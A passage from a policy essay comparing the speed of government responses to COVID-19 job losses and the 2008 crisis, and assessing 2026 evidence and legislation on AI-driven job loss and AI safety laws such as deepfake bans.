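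New unemployment claims had risen to ten times their usual level within three weeks. *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the state agencies by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, measured the time from the CARES Act to each state's first payment. The average was 25 days for the benefit supplement, 38 for newly covered workers and 50 for the extra weeks of benefits, and individual programmes took from 3 to 111 days.

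| | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in place | Short-time work, for decades | Payroll tax records | State unemployment insurance |
| Law clock from 11 March | 2 days | 14 days | 16 days |
| Delivery clock | Support backdated to 1 March | Claims opened after 26 days | First $600 payments after 25 days on average |
| Coverage | Applications for over 10 million workers by the end of April | 9.6 million jobs by 20 September | 57 million new claims by 1 August |

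Britain's new scheme and America's old one made their first payments about equally quickly, but many American workers waited much longer for their money. HMRC paid 99.5 per cent of furlough claims within six working days. In America, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General later estimated that at least 6.2 million workers had waited a month or more. The office's first audit cites a news report of a man who had lost his home and car by the time his money came.

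The National Audit Office also compared Britain with nine countries that had economies of similar size. Most got their schemes running faster, and eight of the nine had an existing scheme to adapt. But six set up new schemes anyway, so part of their advantage may have come from having officials who knew the work. Nine countries are too few to separate that effect from other differences, such as how early the virus arrived.

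### Why the American supplement was a flat $600

Congress set the federal supplement at $600 a week so that, together with an average state benefit of about $378, it would replace an average worker's whole wage. Most states pay roughly half of a person's former wage up to a ceiling, so a flat supplement gave people on low wages more than they had earned. In a state that replaces half of wages, someone who had earned $500 a week would receive $250 from the state and $600 from the federal government, or 170 per cent of the lost wage. Anybody who had earned less than $1,200 a week would receive more than their old wage.

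Republican senators objected, and 47 of them voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020) reported that states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for a cap. Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) blamed state mainframes built on 1950s technology, which could not calculate a different supplement for each person. Researchers at the University of Chicago estimated that 68 per cent of eligible unemployed workers would receive more in benefits than they had lost in earnings.

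The payment system shaped the law as well as its delivery. States with modern computers began paying the self-employed 8 days sooner than states that were still planning to modernise, and began paying the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner. Modernisation made no difference to how soon states paid the $600 supplement, presumably because old computers can also add the same sum to every payment.

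The weakness was known, but few voters notice an underfunded benefit office until they need it. States entered the pandemic with the lowest administrative funding for unemployment insurance in fifty years, according to The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid-Off Workers*. The department wanted states to pay 87 per cent of new claimants within two or three weeks. They paid 61.2 per cent on time in the 2022 fiscal year and 69.1 per cent in 2023, long after the surge, according to *Building Resilience* (2025).

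### Fraud, waste and the people left out

Critics of fast schemes say they waste money and invite fraud. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) has the fullest British figures. Furlough and a companion scheme for the self-employed cost £96.9 billion. HMRC estimated that £4.5 billion of this, or 4.6 per cent, was lost to error and fraud, with a possible range of £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion. About half of the estimate was for claims for furloughed employees who were working, and the auditors thought the evidence for that part was weak.

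More money may have gone legally to people who did not need it. The self-employed could claim while they carried on working, and £3.5 billion, or 18 per cent of the value of their first three grants, went to people whose turnover had risen. On average their profits were 14 per cent higher than the year before, but would have been 32 per cent lower without the grants.

American losses were much larger. By January 2021 the states had drawn $392 billion for the three CARES Act programmes. The inspector general warned that at least $39.2 billion of this was at risk of improper payment, based on the 10 per cent error rate typical of ordinary years. Two-fifths of the states had not run the required checks against employers' records and immigration data. In 2023 Congress's auditors estimated that fraud alone had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance during the pandemic.

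The usual defence of acting quickly is that delay also does damage, and British officials had reason to think speed was worth some waste. Unemployment peaked at just over 5 per cent, half the level that official forecasters had predicted in July 2020. Employers made 134,000 people redundant between April and June 2020, against 311,000 in the worst three months of 2009. The forecast is an imperfect comparison because it assumed that the schemes would close in October 2020, and the government extended them by eleven months. But only 2.6 per cent of the job moves after furlough ended were due to its withdrawal, which suggests that furlough had not merely postponed mass redundancies.

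Accepting a risk for a few weeks is easier to defend than accepting it for a year. British officials had feared that asking claimants to show a fall in turnover would delay payments and make fraud easier, though other countries had asked from the start. Britain added such a test to its scheme for the self-employed in July 2021, fourteen months after the scheme opened, and saved up to £2.5 billion. HMRC expected to recover only about £1.1 billion of its losses by 2024.

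Britain's reliance on tax records also left people out. As many as 2.9 million people could not use the schemes, some because ministers had limited them to those most in need, and others because HMRC lacked the data to check a claim. About 0.7 million company directors paid themselves in dividends, which tax returns do not distinguish from ordinary investment income. Some 0.4 million short-term contractors were between jobs on the qualifying date. The United States covered people outside its usual system, but that programme was slower to start and harder to police. A government that must pay within weeks cannot both cover people broadly and check their claims strictly unless it already holds good records on them.

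### Banks and mortgage holders in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, during the financial crisis. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, using an emergency power from the 1930s and without needing a vote in Congress. Chatham House credits much of the speed of the 2008 response to such powers, which let officials bypass the usual veto points.

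The Treasury had no such power over the money it wanted for the banks, so it went to Congress. The $700 billion law took 13 days from proposal to signature, and some of its support came from members who owned bank shares. On 28 October, 25 days after the signing, the Treasury paid $115 billion to eight large banks.

The same law allowed the Treasury to help homeowners, but President Obama did not announce the main plan until 18 February 2009, 138 days after the law passed. Details followed on 4 March, according to SIGTARP, the inspector general for the rescue fund. The programme, known as HAMP, had $75 billion to lower monthly mortgage payments, including $50 billion from the rescue fund. The Treasury expected it to help 3 to 4 million borrowers.

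By 1 September 2009 the programme had produced 1,711 permanent reductions. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that about 1.1 million borrowers had begun a trial reduction by the end of February 2010, but fewer than 200,000 had a permanent one. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), 2.8 million homeowners received a foreclosure notice in 2009.

Aid to banks and homeowners came from the same law and the same fund, so a lack of legal authority cannot explain why aid to homeowners took longer. The Treasury could deal with eight banks directly, but it reached homeowners through mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments for lenders. Servicers had to assess each borrower separately and then receive three months of trial payments, so some delay was built into the program.

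Administrative difficulty does not fully explain the slow help for homeowners, however. The Treasury waited four and a half months before announcing a plan, partly because a new president took office in January. GAO also found that the department had cut the office responsible for the programme from 36 posts to 29, after GAO had urged it to make staffing a priority. Helping homeowners was harder than helping banks, but the staff cut suggests that the department also treated it as less urgent.

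HAMP eventually did more than its first year suggested, though too late for families that lost their homes in 2009. The government extended it three times, and when it closed in 2016, about 1 million borrowers still had lower payments, typically by $500 a month, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. By then, lenders had also copied its rules for their own customers.

### Veto points in an emergency and afterwards

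Rival parties controlled the two chambers of Congress, but both passed the CARES Act within days, the Senate by 96 to 0. Four months later, the same Congress could not agree on whether to continue the act's $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits.

The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players helps explain this. A law changes only if everybody who can block it prefers the new version to what will happen otherwise. In March 2020 the alternative was millions of people with no income, and nearly any bill looked better. By the summer the parties disagreed. House Democrats had voted to extend the $600 until the end of January 2021, but Senate Republicans, who thought it discouraged people from going back to work, proposed $200.

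The act ended the supplement on 31 July, when unemployment was still above 10 per cent. Both chambers had to agree to extend it, and their failure to do so left the unemployed with less than either party had proposed. If the supplement had continued until repealed, the same deadlock would have preserved the full $600. President Trump used disaster funds to pay a smaller supplement for some weeks, and Congress restored $300 a week only at the end of December.

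According to *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, central governments met little opposition when they imposed lockdowns, and the parties in office explained much of the difference between countries' rules. Veto players had a strong influence only later, when governments were lifting them.

Having fewer checks on power did not make governments quicker to respond at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* compared 188 countries and found that democracies locked down faster than autocracies, and that leaders' personal traits mattered little. Other researchers have found no systematic link between political institutions and the speed of the response. Much of this research relied on a public log of closures, health measures and economic support in nearly every country, kept by a team at Oxford University.

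Lockdown dates are an imperfect guide to how quickly governments provide income support, because a government can order people to stay at home much faster than it can pay them. Divided authority may do more harm once a law is in force than before. In *Policy performance in crisis*, Shafi and Mallinson studied 80 countries in 2020 and found worse results, measured by cases and deaths, where regions had more power. They did not measure speed, but the finding fits American unemployment insurance, where claimants received benefits under a single act of Congress at dozens of different speeds.

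### What lapsed, and what restarts by itself

Most emergency help in 2020 and 2021 was designed to be temporary, which made it easier to pass but also easier to end. Britain closed its furlough scheme at the end of September 2021, after 18 months. The American emergency programmes for the unemployed ended the same month. A rule that kept people enrolled in Medicaid, the health programme for those on low incomes, lasted until March 2023, and average enrolment then fell by 10 million, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

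The largest loss was probably the expanded child tax credit. In March 2021 Congress raised the credit for that year to as much as $3,600 a child and extended the full amount to families with little or no income. Monthly payments began in July. Child poverty fell from 9.7 per cent in 2020 to 5.2 per cent in 2021, the lowest on record, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These figures use the supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The official measure, which ignores tax credits, fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

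Congress let the expansion expire at the end of 2021. By 2025 the supplemental rate for children was 13.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). The credit does not account for the whole swing, because families had also received one-off stimulus payments in 2021 and prices rose sharply afterwards. Data errors do not explain the swing either. This summer officials corrected errors in the poverty thresholds for 2019 to 2024, and *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) found that the overall rates moved by no more than 0.3 points in any year.

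Congress later set the credit at $2,200, but its value still depends on a family's earnings. *The Kid Angle*, from the children's campaign group First Focus, points out that a family can lose the credit when a parent loses a job, which is when the family needs it most.

An automatic trigger starts or extends help when an indicator passes a set level. American unemployment insurance already had one. When unemployment in a state rises far enough, people who have used up their other benefits can get up to 13 more weeks. By the end of May 2020, 44 states had qualified. Congress had raised the federal share of the cost, but nobody had to pass a new law for each state or guess when the slump would end. If Congress had tied the $600 weekly supplement to unemployment in the same way, the July 2020 dispute would have been about changing a payment that people were still receiving.

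Regulators use triggers too. After 2008 they began to score the world's largest banks, and a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Chatham House counts this among the lasting reforms that followed the crisis, along with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators. These reforms took longer than the bank rescue. Congress passed its main banking reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed.

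Short-time work has lasted because German governments never had to renew it as an emergency measure. Between crises, few firms need it and it shrinks, but the agency keeps its experience of running it. The CARES Act offered American states money to set up similar programmes. Twenty-seven states already had one, and Virginia passed a law to create one.

A trigger responds only to what its indicator measures. One tied to unemployment would not have helped the hand-loom weavers, whose trade kept growing while their pay collapsed.

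## AI and job loss: which conditions are present in 2026

The clearest sign so far that AI is causing job loss is that employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for tasks AI can do, while keeping their existing staff. German manufacturers followed the same pattern when they adopted robots. Job losses of this kind are slow to show up in benefit claims, and voters are slow to notice them.

### The evidence on jobs

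*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Base pay changed little, and employers had mainly cut hiring rather than dismissed more people. Employment fell mostly in occupations where AI does the task itself, and was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do the task.

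The gap has widened since the study first appeared in August 2025. In November 2025, using data up to September, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16 per cent. It persists when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allow for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Part of the gap also opened before generative AI arrived. They call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

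Unemployment figures for graduates show no such change. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It finds no significant rise, either in the rate itself or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raises the rate by nearly two points but does not change the result.

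Both findings can be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and serves coffee instead is missing from the software payrolls but counts as employed in the household survey. The survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so a small rise would be hard to detect. Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that found sizeable declines linked to AI and four that found little effect or a different cause.

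French data show a similar pattern to the American payrolls. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations that AI can most easily perform or assist. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

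Few American workers say they have lost a job to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned last summer. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it. The count of lost jobs leaves out any that employers never advertised because of AI.

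If the August 2025 payroll study counts as the first outside evidence of harm, governments have now had about 15 months to respond with a law.

### What legislators talk about

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, which produced 19,411 candidates, and used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. The model also classified whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker proposed to do. It had no access to the speaker's party. On 538 speeches that a human had also coded, the model's labels matched the human's 97.8 per cent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work, and were somewhat less accurate on the proposals.

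Enabling and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the responses that speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation only 2.3 per cent. Compensation here covers income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income. Speakers in the 33 parliaments mentioned it about 125 times in more than three years.

The table shows how the party families differed. Each percentage is a share of the speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could count under both headings.

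| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement |

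Radical-right politicians speak about AI much as mainstream conservatives do, in terms of national strength and the danger of falling behind. Theirs is the most surprising position, because people whose jobs robots threatened were more likely to vote for the radical right. After allowing for ideology, parties in government were also more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, so the parties best placed to pass a law are less inclined to describe a problem that needs one.

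The 2.3 per cent figure probably understates the interest in redistribution, because Chueri and Törnberg counted taxes meant to discourage firms from replacing workers as regulation. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2 per cent of the regulation category, behind copyright and the creative industries at 36.1 per cent. Counting all the safeguards as compensation would raise its share to only about 8 per cent.

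Speeches also don't always lead to laws. The share of speeches about AI and work tripled between 2023 and early 2026, but only to about one in 175. The speech collection covers mainly lower houses and ends in April 2026, so it misses the American proposals of last summer and autumn, several of which came from senators.

### Bills in Washington

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly dealt with AI's effects on jobs. They are the AI Workforce Training Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Workforce of the Future Act. The bills would mostly collect better data or support training, and none has become law.

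Several of the bills have support from both parties. Google, which backs a number of them, lists the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Maggie Hassan as sponsors of the PREPARE Act. According to the news site MeriTalk, the commission bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers, and the commission would send Congress its first report within seven months. Studies and training cost AI companies little, so the companies have no reason to oppose these bills.

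GovAI doubts that officials can reliably tell which layoffs AI has caused, or expand training fast enough if job losses come quickly. Training may also appeal less to workers at risk than governments tend to assume, as the European surveys on automation suggested.

Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, sponsored the more ambitious proposals, which would tax the AI industry or pay workers who lose their jobs to AI.

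| Proposal | Who would pay | What workers would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June 2026 | Leading AI companies, by giving the government a 50% share | Dividends and public spending | Introduced |
| Casar, August 2026 | Companies that sell AI, or that use open models to cut staff costs | Public jobs in housing, infrastructure and care | Introduced |
| Kelly, September 2026 | The largest technology companies, through taxes on AI and digital advertising | Training, national service jobs and higher unemployment benefits | Introduced |
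| Wyden, October 2026 | Data-centre operators, under a separate tax bill | Longer and wider unemployment benefits, and pay while retraining | Draft |

Sanders's bill would make the public a part-owner of the AI industry (Bramwell, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. Tokens are the small chunks of text or other data that a model processes. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the jobs programme could grow when more people needed it (Office of Representative Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

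Senator Mark Kelly would put the money in a trust fund called the AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for worker programmes and larger unemployment benefits (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). It is hard to define what to tax. The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. File size is a poor guide to how much work a computer did on the file, let alone how many workers the computer replaced.

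Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closest to the automatic help that worked in 2020. *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes minimum standards for state unemployment benefits, a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the system, such as gig workers, and a programme called Transition Wages for people displaced by AI. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that regular benefits, which now last up to 26 weeks, could last 52 when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. People who retrained could get up to 26 weeks more.

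Much of Wyden's plan predates the alarm about AI. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) published a draft of the same reform in April 2021, after the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in the state systems, and Wyden introduced versions in 2023 and 2025. A proposal has therefore been ready for five years, and Kingdon counts a ready proposal among the three things a policy window needs. But bills that have not passed die when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats were in the minority in the Senate when Wyden released the plan, and Blake judged its chances in the Republican-led Finance Committee to be poor.

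Outside Washington, governments have done little specifically for people who lose work to AI. American states have mostly regulated how employers use AI. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. Since March 2025 New York has asked firms that give notice of mass layoffs whether AI or automation was a cause. Singapore's parliament was one of the two that talked most about AI and work in Chueri and Törnberg's data. In April 2025 the country began its first temporary benefit for the unemployed, which pays lower- and middle-income workers up to S$6,000 over six months, whether or not AI caused their job loss.

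### White-collar fear and what it leads people to want

Elites look more exposed to AI than they were to robots, because AI can do parts of the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Rehm's work on how evenly risk is spread suggests that professionals would become more willing to pay for insurance if they thought their risk was close to everyone else's.

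Payroll evidence does not yet show AI job losses among people with political influence. The people losing out are 22 to 25 years old, and they have less money and vote less often than older people. Experienced professionals, who are more likely to know a legislator, still have their jobs. Their children may not find jobs, but research on legislators' daughters suggests that exposure through a relative may not have much political effect.

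General worry about AI and jobs is widespread. Blake cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. "Protecting" could mean money, training or limits on the technology. Chueri and Törnberg's review of earlier surveys found support for slowing or regulating technological change as well as for cushioning its effects, so a government could respond to the worry without transferring any income to workers who lose out.

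*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, and they were the most supportive of redistribution. The others valued it mainly for purpose, company or status. When these workers expected AI to harm their industry, their pessimism about politics and their belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply.

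These motives were about equally common among white-collar and blue-collar workers. One worker in five would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary (21 per cent of white-collar workers and 17 per cent of blue-collar workers). White-collar job losses might therefore lead more readily to anger at the political system than to demand for benefits. Jacobs interviewed people only once, so he cannot tell whether fear of AI makes people pessimistic or pessimists are more likely to fear AI. None of this is direct evidence that exposure to AI has made professionals want more redistribution.

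### Has the state favoured AI companies?

The compensatory argument depends on a government favour that the public can see. The best-documented one is a tax rule called 100 per cent bonus depreciation, which lets American companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that data centres can also get tax breaks for investing in poor areas and for property trusts.

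The immediate deduction is worth less than it sounds because it gives a company its tax savings sooner without increasing them. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million whether it deducts the cost immediately or evenly over five years. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, getting the money sooner is worth about $26 million, or 2.6 per cent of the cost. On $300 billion of spending, that would come to nearly $8 billion. But any profitable business that buys equipment can claim the same deduction, so it would be hard to persuade voters that this resembles sending one man to war and excusing another.

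Wyden and Senator Mark Warner both propose ending the deduction for data centres. They have unexpected support on subsidies from Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whom Leddy quotes as saying that the place to start is "nixing all the subsidies". Ending a tax break removes the grievance without paying anyone who lost a job, unless the same law also directs the money to them.

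Casar's more promising argument is that the tax code rewards companies for automating. An employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on the software that replaces the clerk. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution agree that the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. But they would change how all capital is taxed, because they think a special tax on AI would slow its spread and raise too little money. The Tax Foundation, which favours neutral taxes, would likewise tax the profits from AI rather than single out data centres, which it fears firms would then build abroad.

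Most of the campaigning relies on other ideas of fairness. Wyden's white paper aims its tax at the firms "causing the data center boom and most able to pay", according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). That combines responsibility for harm with ability to pay, and left and right disagree about ability to pay. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, endorsed Kelly's bill, arguing that companies bringing in AI should pay to repair the damage. This argument may also persuade conservatives, who often accept that people should pay for damage they cause. But it works only if people agree on who caused what damage, and the evidence on jobs does not yet settle that.

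In the British pandemic experiment, the claim that the government had failed to tax excess profits raised support. Nobody seems to have built a campaign on that claim.

### Unions and data centres

Organised labour is lobbying for legislation on AI, but no strike or riot over AI job losses seems to have alarmed a government in the way that the Swing riots alarmed English voters. *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, includes endorsements from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, published a statement in 2026 urging Congress to act and complaining that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive AI legislation.

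People who were never hired are badly placed to organize. They have no shared workplace and no employer they could hurt by stopping work. Each may blame their rejections on bad interviews rather than on AI.

Data centres are different, because people can see them from the road and blame them for their electricity bills. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building new ones until the country had safeguards. The House of Representatives has passed a Republican-led bill to shield households from the centres' energy costs, but a single Democratic senator blocked it in September, saying that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* (2026). No bill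 to pay displaced workers appears to have got as far.

Wyden's tax would link the slow harm of job loss to the visible harm of data centres, because data-centre operators would pay and displaced workers would benefit. Representative Andrea Salinas would tax the centres' electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. But she would spend the money on things such as public land, affordable housing and hazardous-waste cleanup. Communities near a data centre have a stronger claim on the money than a graduate in another state, and they are better organised.

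Job loss from AI has had no focusing event either. The closest substitute is a measurement, as with the ozone hole, and the payroll gap of 19 per cent could serve as one. But an equally respectable study found no rise in graduate unemployment, whereas no comparable study contradicted the main ozone finding.

### Would an automatic trigger fire?

The 2025 version of Wyden's bill had three triggers for 13 extra weeks of benefits, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025). A state would qualify if its own unemployment rate, or the national one, averaged at least 5.5 per cent over three months. It would also qualify if the national three-month average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year, or if 5 per cent of the labour force was drawing unemployment benefits.

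Suppose that exposed occupations would have employed four million Americans aged 22 to 25 if hiring had kept pace. A 19 per cent gap then means 760,000 missing jobs. In a labour force of about 170 million, that would add 0.45 points to the unemployment rate if everyone who missed out on one of these jobs was out of work and looking. Many will have taken other jobs or gone back to college. The gap also opened over more than three years, so the rise within any one year would be at most about 0.15 points, less than a third of the half-point trigger.

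The trigger based on benefit claims would be even less sensitive, because people who have never held a job usually cannot claim benefits. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for better unemployment insurance, says most jobless Americans are already ineligible.

Layoffs could also fail to set off the triggers if they came slowly. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). If that took ten years and each person needed six months to find new work, about 0.3 per cent of the labour force would be out of work because of AI at any time, too few to set off the half-point trigger. If the same losses came within two years, the figure would be about 1.6 per cent, enough to set it off. Such triggers respond to how fast people lose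 jobs and do not measure how much less their new jobs pay.

Casar's tax would have the same blind spot, although companies would pay the basic rate even if unemployment stayed low. Wyden's Transition Wages avoid it, but somebody would have to decide whether AI had displaced each applicant. Officials rejected every early petition under Trade Adjustment Assistance because of a similar test. New York's question to employers would help little, since a firm has no reason to admit that it replaced people with software.

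The jobseeker's allowance looks like the most useful part of the draft for this kind of loss because it needs neither a trigger nor proof of the cause, though that depends on how the final rules treat people with no work history. A better trigger could follow the hiring of young people, or their employment in exposed occupations compared with others, using ADP's monthly records. Congress would probably want official figures instead of one company's data, but the gap is smaller in the national surveys.

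### Faster than robots and imports, or not

Almost everyone knows AI by name, unlike earlier shocks, so people who lose out may be less inclined to blame trade or migrants. Politicians are discussing its effect on jobs before most of the damage has happened, and bills are already written. A few very rich companies would probably pay for the response. Democrats are also competing to lead on the issue. In August, NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted about half a dozen rival approaches within the party.

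Those advantages have limits. Competition within one party produces bills, but passing them requires votes from the other party or control of both Congress and the White House. A few rich payers can also organise more easily than millions of scattered beneficiaries, as Olson argued. People can name the technology without knowing which job losses it caused, and so far those harmed are mostly people who were never hired. If Congress acts soon, a law on data collection or training is more likely than a new benefit, because the companies support it and both parties can vote for it. Such a law might delay a benefit by letting legislators say that they have dealt with the problem.

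The two outcomes would look different in several measurements.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | What would favour a fast redistributive response |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses work | Young people whom firms do not hire | Layoffs of experienced staff in exposed jobs |
| Graduate unemployment each summer | No significant rise | A rise that older graduates do not share |
| The gap in official data | Smaller than in ADP's records | A gap of similar size |
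| Sponsors of benefit and tax bills | Democrats and Sanders | Republican co-sponsors, or a committee vote |
| Compensation in parliamentary speeches | 2.3% of responses | A steady rise, especially on the radical right |
| Union action | Endorsements | Strikes over job cuts |

The number of new bills is a poor indicator, because members of Congress can introduce as many as they like with little effort. Layoffs of experienced staff would be the best indicator, because they would affect several conditions at once. The people laid off would have savings, belong to professional bodies and vote regularly, and their employers would have to tell them they had lost their jobs.

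A recession would make the results harder to interpret. Unemployment would rise for ordinary reasons, the existing triggers would take effect, and Congress would probably extend unemployment benefits as it did in 2020. People who had lost jobs to AI would get that help along with other unemployed people, and it would end when the recession did.

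## AI safety laws: which came quickly and which did not

Legislators have responded within months to some of AI's dangers, mostly where it harms children or puts real women's faces on sexual images. In April 2025, for example, the U.S. House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for a bill against fake nude pictures. Legislators have been slower to act on catastrophic risk, the possibility that a very capable system could help someone kill large numbers of people or escape its makers' control, and they have accepted weaker measures. Congress has passed no law for people who lose work to AI.

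### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording of a real person made or altered with AI. On 2 October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke to messages from a friend saying nude pictures of her were on social media, according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. Another student had used AI to make nude pictures of her and eight other girls from innocent photos. Broadband Breakfast's *Bill Targeting Deepfake Porn Unanimously Passes Senate* reports that her mother's pleas to platforms such as Snapchat went unanswered until Senator Ted Cruz stepped in. The images then came down within an hour.

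Cruz introduced a bill on 18 June 2024 (LegiScan, *US SB4569*, 2024), and Berry and her mother testified to a Senate committee eight days later. The bill expired when that Congress ended, but the Senate unanimously passed a new version on 13 February 2025. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Publishing real or fake intimate images without consent immediately became a federal crime. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this requirement on 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

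The law took nearly 20 months measured from Berry's case, or more than five and a half years from 2019, when the research firm Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as pornography. Most of the women in those early videos were actresses and singers. Congress acted after cheap apps had let schoolchildren do the same to their classmates.

The event that prompted Europe to act came in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures. Thousands of women and teenagers reported that users had asked it to undress them in photos. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, warned technology companies, "If they don't act, we will", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

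Britain could act within weeks because Parliament had already made creating such images a crime in a 2025 act, and ministers only had to bring the offence into force. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that ministers sped this up in mid-January.

The European Union had no such offence ready, but it was already considering changes to the AI Act, its main law on AI. The Commission had proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, weeks before the scandal, to simplify the act and delay parts of it. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photos. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that it "was seen as an opportunity" to fill a gap in the law. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on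 a text in early May, and the governments gave final approval on 29 June, six months after Grok's new feature appeared.

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not put such systems on the market without adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

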